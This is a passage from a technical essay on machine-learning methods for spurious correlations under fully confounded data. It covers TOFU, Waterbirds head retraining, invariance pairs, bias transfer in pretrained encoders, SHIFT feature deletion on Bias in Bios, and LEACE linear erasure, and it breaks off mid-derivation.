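The method begins like PI, by training a classifier on each source environment and using it to split the other environment's examples into those it predicts correctly and those it gets wrong. In the table of 1,000 images labelled 0, the correctly predicted images were green and the others red. The method therefore treats two images with the same label as similar in colour if both were predicted correctly or both incorrectly, and as different in colour otherwise.

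The comparison has to be between images with the same label. If it included both labels, the correct predictions would be green 0s and red 1s, so knowing that a prediction was correct would not reveal the image's colour.

A theorem supports this step. Take two batches of correctly classified examples, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a batch of misclassified ones, $X_3$, all from the same environment and with the same label. Let $\bar Z$ be the average value of the spurious feature in a batch. For large enough batches,

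$$\| \bar Z(X_1) - \bar Z(X_2) \| < \| \bar Z(X_1) - \bar Z(X_3) \|.$$

With the numbers above, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are entirely green and $X_3$ is entirely red, so the left side is zero. More generally, the averages of two random batches of correctly classified examples converge to the same value, while misclassified examples have a different average. The proof relies on idealised assumptions, including that each classifier has learned the true label probabilities in its own environment and that core and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label.

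TOFU turns the inequality into a training objective for a new encoder, $f_Z$. With $\bar f_Z$ for its average output on a batch, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \| \bar f_Z(X_1) - \bar f_Z(X_2) \|^2 - \| \bar f_Z(X_1) - \bar f_Z(X_3) \|^2 + \delta \big).$$

This is called a triplet loss because it compares three items at a time. It is zero once the distance between the right and wrong batches exceeds the distance between the two right batches by a margin $\delta$. Until then, training pulls $X_1$ and $X_2$ together and pushes $X_3$ away. The loss covers every label and both directions between the environments.

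The theorem doesn't guarantee that $f_Z$ represents only colour. If a source classifier also used shape, its mistakes would include oddly written digits, and $f_Z$ could learn to recognise those too. This may do little harm after the transfer, since the features that make a 0 or 1 look odd don't distinguish 2s from 3s.

On the target task, the method runs $f_Z$ on the training images and clusters the outputs within each label. If most 2s are green and some are red, the 2s should split into a green cluster and a red one, and so should the 3s. The final step trains a new classifier to minimise the loss in the worst cluster, which is group DRO with clusters in place of hand-labelled groups.

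### How well it worked

TOFU averaged 79.3% over the 12 transfers, while the next best method, joint training, averaged 56.4%. An oracle model, which was given the true value of the spurious feature, averaged 79.6%. Since the oracle uses the same kind of worst-group training, its small lead over TOFU suggests that the clusters were nearly as useful as the true groups.

The contrast with direct transfer also makes sense, because a reused encoder has to represent the target's core feature and exclude the spurious one, while $f_Z$ only has to represent the spurious feature. The final classifier learns the core feature from the target data. In the beer reviews, the planted word is the same for look and palate, so it transfers easily even where the core task's vocabulary does not.

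Part of the gain may come from how Bao and colleagues chose each method's settings. They tuned the other methods by average accuracy on the biased validation set, which favours classifiers that use the spurious feature, but tuned TOFU by its worst accuracy across validation clusters. Being able to tune this way is a real advantage of having the clusters, but it means the 22.9-point lead combines better training with better model selection.

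The experiments on CelebA were closer to practical use because the spurious features occurred naturally. The researchers split the source photographs into two environments by one recorded attribute, then tried to reduce biases linked to other attributes without giving the method those attributes. Averaged over 38 of them, worst-group accuracy was 84.86% for TOFU and 66.80% for the best alternative. So the representation can pick up natural spurious features, including several at once.

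Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters will reflect something irrelevant if the source and target tasks share no biases. The method could also do harm if the target task were to sort digits by ink, because worst-cluster training discourages a classifier from using the feature that defines the clusters.

### A target without counterexamples

All these target datasets contained exceptions to the spurious correlation. In the digit tasks, about one image in ten had a colour that did not match its label. $f_Z$ can only find exceptions that are already in the data.

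Suppose the target data are 500 images of 0s and 500 of 1s with clean labels, $f_Z$ detects colour perfectly, and the method makes two clusters per label.

| | Colour matches the label in 90% of images | Colour always matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of 0s | 450 green, 50 red | all green in both |
| Clusters of 1s | 450 red, 50 green | all red in both |
| Colour rule, worst cluster | 0% | 100% |
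| Shape rule, worst cluster | 100% | 100% |

If the training data contain a few exceptions, the red 0s and green 1s form their own clusters, and the colour rule is ruled out because it gets them wrong. If there are none, the method has to split the green 0s by something else, such as small differences in shade or stroke. The colour rule and the digit rule are then both right about every image in every cluster, so neither worst-cluster training nor validation clusters can distinguish them. Grouping all the images by colour regardless of label doesn't help either, because the green cluster would contain only 0s and the red cluster only 1s.

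The method should weaken well before that point. Its clusters can at best match the true groups, and group DRO did badly even with the true groups in Park and colleagues' coloured-digit experiments once counterexamples became very rare.

Ordinary training also fails on fully confounded data, but it fails because it lacks the information that colour is misleading. Here, $f_Z$ supplies that information, which comes from the mistakes in the source environments and from the researchers' assumption that the two tasks share a bias. The method still fails because the clustering step can't use the information without counterexamples.

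### Other uses for the colour representation

The simplest use of $f_Z$ is to alert a developer to confounding. If $f_Z$ divides the target images into two clusters that coincide with the labels, the labels are confounded with a feature that was misleading elsewhere. The developer could then run $f_Z$ on unlabelled images to check whether both colours occur in other combinations, and label the images in which they seem to.

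It could also replace the extra labels that DivDis needs to choose between its heads. A developer could use $f_Z$ to identify and discard the head whose answers follow the colour clusters. To make the heads disagree, this would need unlabelled images that break the correlation between shape and colour. Those images might come from the source task, since Pagliardini and colleagues got good results on the digits 0 to 4 with unlabelled images of 5 to 9.

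Another option is to remove the spurious feature from the target representation. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes a method that identifies and removes spurious features, then fine-tunes the classifier on what remains. It needs no labels for the spurious feature, because it assumes that a network becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger than the core one. On fully confounded data, the method could identify the spurious feature only through that assumption, which would be wrong if the task were to sort the digits by colour and colour were the stronger feature. A representation learned from a source task could replace the assumption. But the removal step would also have to be learned from source images, because on the diagonal target images, whatever predicts colour also predicts shape. The result would be another encoder meant to be invariant, and a new head could still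 rely on any colour information left in it.

The encoder does not need to be perfectly clean if training penalises the classifier's sensitivity to colour. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) mentions earlier work that penalises a model's gradient in the directions of spurious features. The gradient measures how the score would change if the input changed slightly, so the penalty can differ between two classifiers that agree on every training image.

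For a linear score $a \cdot s + b \cdot c$, with shape $s$ and colour $c$ again coded as 1 or −1, fitting the diagonal images only requires $a + b = 1$. The score's sensitivity to colour is $b$, so penalising $b^2$ gives $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, which is the shape rule.

In practice, $f_Z$ would give a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the supposed colour direction also includes an amount $\varepsilon$ of shape. A very strong penalty then requires $\varepsilon a + b = 0$, and together with $a + b = 1$ this gives a green 1 the score

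$$a - b = \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

The score is positive, and so correct, whenever $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1. For example, it is about 0.33 when $\varepsilon = -0.5$. The direction can therefore be quite inaccurate, as long as it contains more colour than shape. Deep networks are harder to control, because a score that is insensitive to a slight change of tint can still change when green turns to red.

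*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022), by two of the three researchers behind TOFU, drops the source task. It searches a single dataset for a split into two parts such that a classifier trained on one part does badly on the other. The method moves correctly predicted examples out of the second part and leaves the mistakes, which tend to be examples of under-represented kinds. Group DRO can then use the parts as groups. The method is more convenient when no related task is available, and the splits it found correlated with biases people had identified. But it uses only one task's inputs and labels, so the swap argument applies in full when the data are fully confounded. There are no red 0s to put in the second part, and a classifier that learns colour from some of the diagonal images will be right about the others. TOFU's source task is therefore more useful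 for this problem than the splitting method.

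## Bird photographs and encoders pretrained on large image sets

Frozen encoders did well on birds in Bao and colleagues' transfer experiments. Those encoders were trained on a source task chosen because it shared the target's bias, but most developers start with an encoder that someone else pretrained on a large collection of general photographs. Such encoders usually represent birds well, but they also represent land and water, so a new head trained on confounded images can use either the bird or the background.

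### How Waterbirds is built

The usual test of this problem is Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues combined birds from one set of photographs with backgrounds from another. These are the numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 240 counterexamples make up 5% of the 4,795 images. Deleting them gives the fully confounded version that Lee and colleagues used to test DivDis. In the test set, background and bird type are independent. The validation set is also fairly balanced, which matters because many methods use it for tuning and some train on it. Because the images are composites, researchers can swap or erase a background without changing the bird, which is much harder with ordinary photographs.

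### Retraining only the head

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on biased data in the ordinary way, then kept the encoder fixed and replaced the head with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and for recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rare group.

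| Encoder's training data | Original head | Head retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds without counterexamples | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA without blond men | 21.7% | 89.0% |

Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training images, scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

The second row is the most relevant here. An encoder trained on fully confounded images still represented birds well, although its original head relied mostly on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained without counterexamples scored 38.4% in its worst group on the normal test images and 94% on those with grey backgrounds.

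Much of this came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With an encoder trained only on Waterbirds, the original head scored 6.9% and the retrained head 53.9%. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then tested how much training on Waterbirds adds to a pretrained encoder in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by fitting balanced heads to encoders before and after that training.

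| Pretrained encoder | Before training on Waterbirds | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNext Large, larger version of ImageNet | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The stronger encoder gained almost nothing from training on Waterbirds. The larger version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so the encoder's pretraining labels already covered the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. On CelebA, the best result was 88.3% without training the encoder on the dataset and 92.2% with it. Encoders improved more from training on the target data when it consisted of medical scans or satellite pictures, which look less like the pretraining photographs.

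### Available features and selected features

All of these retrained heads had learned from counterexamples. The balanced Waterbirds set had about 500 images, so about 250 showed a bird on the wrong background, slightly more than in the whole original training set. The results show that the encoders represent the core feature, but not that a head trained on confounded data would use it.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) measured how much the head's training data matter. They froze three pretrained encoders and trained one set of heads on the ordinary Waterbirds training images and another on a similar number of images with balanced backgrounds.

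| Frozen encoder | Head trained on biased images | Head trained on balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.6% |

The gap is 23 points for the oldest encoder and six for DINOv2, so better pretraining makes a biased head much less harmful. But the biased images still included the 240 counterexamples. If the argument from the text study applies here, a strongly regularised head trained without counterexamples would rely on whichever of the two features had the longer vector.

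What a new head can recover is also an unreliable guide to what an encoder has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on fully confounded dominoes, with clothing or vehicles below the digits. As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the original heads ignored the lower half, but a new head trained on balanced data could recover the clothing with high accuracy. However, an encoder trained on the digits alone did about as well, with 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Apparently, the confounded training had taught the network little about the lower half, and the new head used general image features that any training on digits would produce.

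### Separating birds from backgrounds

If a head trained on biased images relies on the background, a developer might try to remove background information from the representation before training the head. Darbinyan and colleagues found this difficult even when they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the bird. They scored each of the encoder's outputs, or neurons, by how much it depended on the bird's pixels compared with the background's, then trained a head on only the neurons that depended most on the bird.

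With ResNet-50, keeping only the best 100 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, still far below the balanced head's 82.9%. With DINOv2, selecting neurons brought no real benefit. Its neurons had similar scores, which suggests that most of them respond to both bird and background. This resembles the earlier encoder with outputs $s + c$ and $s - c$, where both outputs contain colour, which cancels only when they are added.

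Darbinyan and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of neurons that would separate the features. They trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the representation $z$ to a new list of numbers and then reconstructs $z$ from that list. The list has three parts: $z_y$ for the bird, $z_c$ for the background and $z_n$ for everything else. The training loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\|\hat z - z\| + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c).$$

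The first two terms are the usual classification losses for predicting the bird type $y$ from $z_y$ and the background $c$ from $z_c$. The third penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat z$. The last penalises statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$, which discourages them from carrying the same information. After training the autoencoder, the researchers trained a head on $z_y$ alone. They also tried keeping only the 20 directions in which $z_y$ varied most.

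| Frozen encoder | Head on $z$ | Head on $z_y$ | Head on 20 directions of $z_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% |

For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, this comes within about a point of the balanced heads. So a linear map can mostly undo the entanglement in their features.

The method needs a background label for every training image, and it needs counterexamples. Darbinyan and colleagues repeated images from the small groups until all four groups were the same size, so each waterbird on land appeared about 62 times. With fully confounded data, there would be no counterexamples to repeat, and the last term of the loss would penalise $z_y$ and $z_c$ for predicting bird and background correctly, since the two always agree. A developer could instead train the autoencoder on a source task that has all four combinations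 and apply it to the target task, if the encoder represents backgrounds the same way in both tasks.

Another option is to remove the background before the encoder receives the image. *$A^2$* (2026) does this with self-supervised vision transformers. The grey-background test suggests that this could work even for a network trained on confounded data. Removal is only possible when the spurious feature occupies its own part of the image, so it would not work for the ink colour of a digit.

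### Pairs that differ only in the background

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) address the case where whole groups are missing. Their method, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (IPG), adds a small set of image pairs to the confounded training data. Each pair shows the same bird on land and on water. IPG trains the whole network, whereas Bai and colleagues used similar pairs to constrain the head on a frozen encoder.

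For each image, IPG multiplies every output of the encoder by the weight that the head gives it for each class. The resulting table $R$ records how much each feature contributes to each class. For a pair with tables $R_i$ and $R_i'$, the method penalises the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|R_i - R_i'\|_F.$$

A network could bring this to zero by treating all images alike, so a second term keeps the tables of different classes at least a fixed distance apart. Each training step first corrects the network to reduce these penalties, then takes an ordinary step on the confounded images. If the network gives different answers to the two images in more pairs than a set tolerance allows, the method shrinks the ordinary step to a fraction of the size of the correction. For Waterbirds, the researchers set the tolerance to zero and the fraction to a tenth, so the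 correction dominated throughout.

The method was tested with 124 pairs on fully confounded Waterbirds, first with the bird as the core feature and then with the background. Of the other two methods in the table, GALS steers the network towards the right part of the image using a description in words, and EPG does so using a box around the object.

| Worst-group accuracy | Naming the bird | Naming the background | Sum |
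|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.9% | 62.7% | 100.6% |
| EPG (best version for birds) | 56.1% | 56.5% | 112.6% |
| GALS | 56.7% | 72.9% | 129.6% |
| IPG | 86.3% | 86.7% | 173.0% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is a check on the swap argument. That argument implies that the two accuracies can add up to at most 100% for a method that uses only the confounded images and their labels. Ordinary training totals 100.6%, and the extra 0.6 points are well within the variation between runs. The other methods exceed the limit because they also used information from a person about which feature mattered, and the pairs conveyed this most effectively.

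The swapped images are close to being counterexamples themselves. The term that keeps classes apart uses the pairs' class labels, so the method has access to labeled images of waterbirds on land. An obvious alternative is to add the 124 swapped images to the training set with their original labels and use group DRO, but the published comparison on Waterbirds doesn't include this. How the method uses the pairs does matter, since adding the pair penalty to training without rescaling the ordinary step gave only 33.1%.

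Few pairs are needed, since 40 gave 83.9% and 1,208 gave 87.0%. The method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, or one and a half times with smaller batches of pairs, which worked equally well. Making good pairs is a more serious difficulty. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 72.8% with exact recolourings, 67.2% when the researchers paired each digit with the most similar one of another colour, and 62.6% with random pairs of the same digit. For CelebA, they used an image generator to change a person's gender and keep the hair colour, but some of the edits also changed the hair, skin tone or pose. IPG raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 74.7%, with large variation between runs, but JTT reached 81.1% without pairs by using the rare examples already in the data.

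Surner and colleagues also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the official validation images, which include counterexamples. A developer with no counterexamples would need another criterion, such as how often the model gives different answers for the two images in a held-out pair.

### Biases that come with the encoder

A pretrained encoder can bring useful features, but also spurious ones that the target data lack. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and pretrained a network on the modified dataset. They then froze the encoder and trained new heads on other tasks, using images without squares. When they added the square to test images, the new classifiers misclassified many that they had previously got right.

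Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the effect but did not remove it. This fits the linear theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because the square never appears in the target data. The researchers also tried adding squares at random to target images of every class, so that the training data showed squares to be irrelevant. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but not with a frozen encoder. Freezing therefore preserves unwanted sensitivities along with the wanted invariance, a drawback missing from the case for frozen reuse.

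The same happened with natural features. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to classify age on photographs in which men were mostly old and women mostly young. They then trained a new head on equal numbers of old and young women, but the model still tended to classify men as old. It did so even when the new head was trained on equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women. Classifiers built on ordinary ImageNet encoders for other tasks, with no planted bias, were sensitive to chain-link patterns, while networks trained from scratch on those tasks were not.

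Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and others to recognise attributes such as hats, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 further attributes. The gender network produced a larger gap in false positives between men and women than the others did for only four of the 11. The inherited bias was worse when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to recognise than gender. The bias faded with more fine-tuning data, after about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the mix of men and women in the fine-tuning set also reduced the bias, in one case by almost half, with no loss of accuracy.

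They suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion, which fits the experiment with random squares. But the optimistic conclusion does not extend to fully confounded data, where the correlation is as strong as it can be, more data of the same kind would contain no counterexamples, and changing the mix of groups would require examples from the missing ones.

A pretrained network can keep focusing on a spurious feature after fine-tuning if the new training data also reward it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied an image network pretrained on ImageNet in which one component focused on the text printed in the corners of chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, the component still focused on this text in 121 of the 123 images originally affected. The text was correlated with how common the disease was at each institution, so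 training did not push the network to ignore it.

Biases from pretraining and fine-tuning can also add up. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a pretrained model that relies on one spurious feature and is fine-tuned on data containing another. Fine-tuning teaches the model the second without removing the first. In their recommendation tasks, a fine-tuned language model did worse on shifted data than either the pretrained model or a model trained from scratch. Their remedy, *LEVI*, combines the pretrained model with a small one trained from scratch, on the assumption that the two will not share spurious features. On fully confounded data the small model would probably learn the confounded feature, so the combination mainly guards against biases from pretraining.

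It is hard to predict which encoders will lead to biased systems. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and found no significant correlation between an encoder's bias and the bias of the system built on it. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result suggests that measuring bias in the encoder is a poor substitute for testing the final classifier. A bigger model is not a reliable solution either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that link images and text, and found that the benefit of scale shrank as biases became more complex and was negligible when several attributes were biased at once.

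### Pretraining without labels

In supervised pretraining on ImageNet, the labels determine what the encoder learns to represent. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. It often alters an image in two random ways, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give both versions similar representations. The developer's choice of alterations therefore determines what the encoder learns to ignore.

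In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual image alterations favour the background. A crop of a Waterbirds image can lose most of the bird but nearly always includes some background. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the four combinations of bird type and background after such alterations. The classifiers confused different bird types on the same background 25.3% of the time, but the same bird type on different backgrounds only 11.2% of the time. Training an encoder to match altered versions of an image therefore tends to group images by background.

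They pretrained encoders from scratch on the biased images and then trained heads on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 48.3%, so balancing the head's data was no longer enough. Balancing the groups during pretraining changed that accuracy by at most three points, and on another dataset it lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. This makes sense if the alterations cause the problem, since they also remove birds from images in a balanced dataset. To stop the encoder from relying on features that are easy to learn, their own method pruned the network's later layers for one of the two versions of each image. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 56.3%.

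The lack of labels does not explain all of this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch with labels, also followed by a balanced head, and reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. A few thousand images are probably too few to learn about birds, with or without labels. When Izmailov and colleagues pretrained the same type of network on ImageNet with and without labels, labels gave the best results, but some of the self-supervised methods came close. DINOv2, which is self-supervised, was the most robust of Darbinyan and colleagues' three encoders under a biased head.

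Large self-supervised encoders can still have the problem. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested one trained to fill in hidden parts of images and found that its gaps between groups were similar to those of other ImageNet models.

If the alterations determine what an encoder ignores, a developer can choose them to target a known spurious feature. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this by cutting out the object in each image, generating new backgrounds for it and training the encoder to represent the resulting versions similarly. This applies the idea behind invariance pairs to pretraining. The pretraining needs no class labels, so the images could come from a source task or from the confounded target data. The method then fine-tunes the network with group DRO, which needs counterexamples. With fully confounded data,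 a developer would have to freeze the encoder and train only a new head, and the result would depend on how much background information remained in the encoder's representations.

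## Biographies and the deletion of gender from a language model

A developer who knows that a pretrained encoder represents a spurious feature can try to delete that feature without first training the encoder on a source task. Language models suit this approach because researchers have tools for finding features in a model's activations and switching them off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on fully confounded data. After the deletion, a new head trained on those data did almost as well as one trained with counterexamples.

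### Male professors and female nurses

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

As with the fully confounded digits, reweighting can't help, because the training set has no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to.

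The researchers measured how often the classifier's answer matched the profession and how often it matched the gender. An answer matches both or neither for male professors and female nurses, but exactly one for female professors and male nurses. A perfect profession classifier therefore has a gender accuracy of 50%. In general, the two accuracies add up to 50% plus the accuracy on male professors and female nurses.

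The first classifier was a linear head on the averaged activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Its predictions matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time, which implies that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses.

### How SHIFT works

The method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from the biased classifier and breaks the model's activations into parts that a person can inspect. For this it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

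$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training uses no labels and penalises both this error and the total activity, so most features are inactive on any given text.

The next step is to find the features that the classifier relies on. Let $m(x)$ be the classifier's loss on a biography. The effect of switching off feature $i$ is

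$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The approximation on the right lets researchers estimate the effect of every feature at once. The researchers used a more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. For Pythia, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep. This step can't separate gender features from profession features, because both help the classifier on the training biographies.

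A person then inspected each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was turned off. The passages came from a general collection of text, so this step needed no new biographies or labels. One feature promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

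Finally, the method sets the rejected features to zero. It can also train a new head on the original confounded biographies with those features still at zero. This retraining is frozen reuse on fully confounded data, with a person's deletions in place of a source task.

### What the deletion achieved

The researchers later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where they rejected 43 of 46 features. The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced test set. A concept bottleneck gives the head only the similarity between the text's representation and each concept vector in a list. Two methods use labels from the balanced set to choose the neurons or features that contribute most to gender accuracy, and the oracle trains its head on balanced data.

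| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
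| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with a new head | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With a new head, SHIFT came within three points of the oracle in the worst group on both models. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered.

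In Gemma, the deletions alone brought gender accuracy close to 50%, but they damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Training a new head repaired this damage without bringing the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label in the head's training data. So profession must have been much easier for the head to use in the edited activations than whatever remained of gender. This is what we should expect if the argument for frozen reuse is correct.

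It is also consistent with the swap argument. The person who inspected the features knew that the task was to classify professions. Someone who wanted to classify gender could have started from the same classifier and switched off the profession features instead.

### Deleting the words instead

Most of the gender information in a biography is in a few obvious words, such as "she" and "Mr". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that simply deleting pronouns and gendered titles works about as well on Pythia. A head trained on the remaining text of the confounded biographies reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% in the worst group. (This used an early layer of the model. At the layer Marks and colleagues had used, average accuracy was 86.5%.)

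The post also tested which of the 55 deletions mattered. Ten of the features came from the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model combines it with its neighbours.

| Features switched off, no new head | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

With another model, a head trained only on the embeddings of the remaining words reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

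That seems fair, though SHIFT has an advantage over deleting words. It can reveal a correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas choosing which words to delete requires already knowing about the correlation. But if SHIFT succeeded here mainly because it had the same effect as deleting words, it may fail on features that no list of words captures. The 45 later features are weak evidence against this, since switching them off still more than doubled the original worst-group accuracy.

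Many follow-up studies use the same biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that matches SHIFT's accuracy on them with fewer features and much less computing time, but this doesn't answer the objection about the dataset. Researchers have also turned the task into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which adds Amazon reviews. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives its score as

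$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on balanced data before the deletion, after it, or for an oracle. SHIFT's results without a new head would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. The low Gemma score reflects damage to profession and not remaining gender bias, so the score mixes two problems, one of which a new head can fix. It does show that the autoencoder matters. *Aligned Training* (2026) changed how the autoencoders were trained and obtained consistently higher scores on a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia.

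### Erasing a single direction

If gender shifts the activations in one direction, a developer can remove it without an autoencoder. Let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. No linear classifier can predict $z$ from the activations $x$ better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for both genders. This is equivalent to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = 0$. *LEACE* (2023) presents a formula that guarantees this while changing the activations as little as possible. With $\sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$, mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

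$$r(x) = x - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}.$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that multiple of $\sigma$. The covariance of the result with $z$ is $\sigma - \sigma = 0$, as required.

The result depends heavily on which data supply $\sigma$. Let $u$ be the shift in the average activation from men to women and $v$ the shift from professors to nurses, and suppose that the two shifts add. The difference between the average woman and the average man is then

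$$u + \beta v, \qquad \beta = P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{man}),$$

and $\sigma$ points in this direction. In the confounded biographies, every woman is a nurse and no man is, so $\beta = 1$ and the direction is $u + v$. That is also the difference between the average nurse and the average professor. Erasing it makes the two training groups identical on average, so no linear head can learn the profession from them. In data where gender and profession are independent, $\beta = 0$ and the formula erases only $u$.

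For example, let $u = (3, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$, with the same amount of noise in every direction.

| Average activation | Before | After erasing $u + v$ | After erasing $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | (−1.5, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Female nurses | (1.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Male nurses | (−1.5, 1) | (−0.92, 1.38) | (0, 1) |
| Female professors | (1.5, −1) | (0.92, −1.38) | (0, −1) |

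After the first erasure, male nurses and female professors still differ, but the training data contain neither, so a head can't learn which is which. After the second, a head trained on the first two rows also gets the last two right. (Even then, erasing $u$ would remove part of $v$ if the two directions overlapped, and all of it if they were parallel.)

A developer could estimate $u$ from biographies of male and female surgeons, for example, as long as gender shifts the activations the same way in those biographies. If the estimate is off by an angle $\theta$ in a direction perpendicular to $v$, a gender shift of length $3\sin\theta$ remains. An error of 10 degrees leaves a shift of 0.52, compared with 2 for profession. A head with a strong penalty on large weights would follow profession unless the error exceeded about 42 degrees. Without the penalty, the head could still use a small but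 reliable gender shift.

### Tests of linear erasure

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured the same problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest drain. About 88% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without did, so $\beta$ was 0.77. After LEACE, a linear classifier's area under the ROC curve for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

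They explain the loss by splitting the erased direction into parts. In terms of the biographies, let $q$ be the share of nurses, $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariance between activations and gender among nurses and among professors, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the share of women in each profession, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average activations. Then

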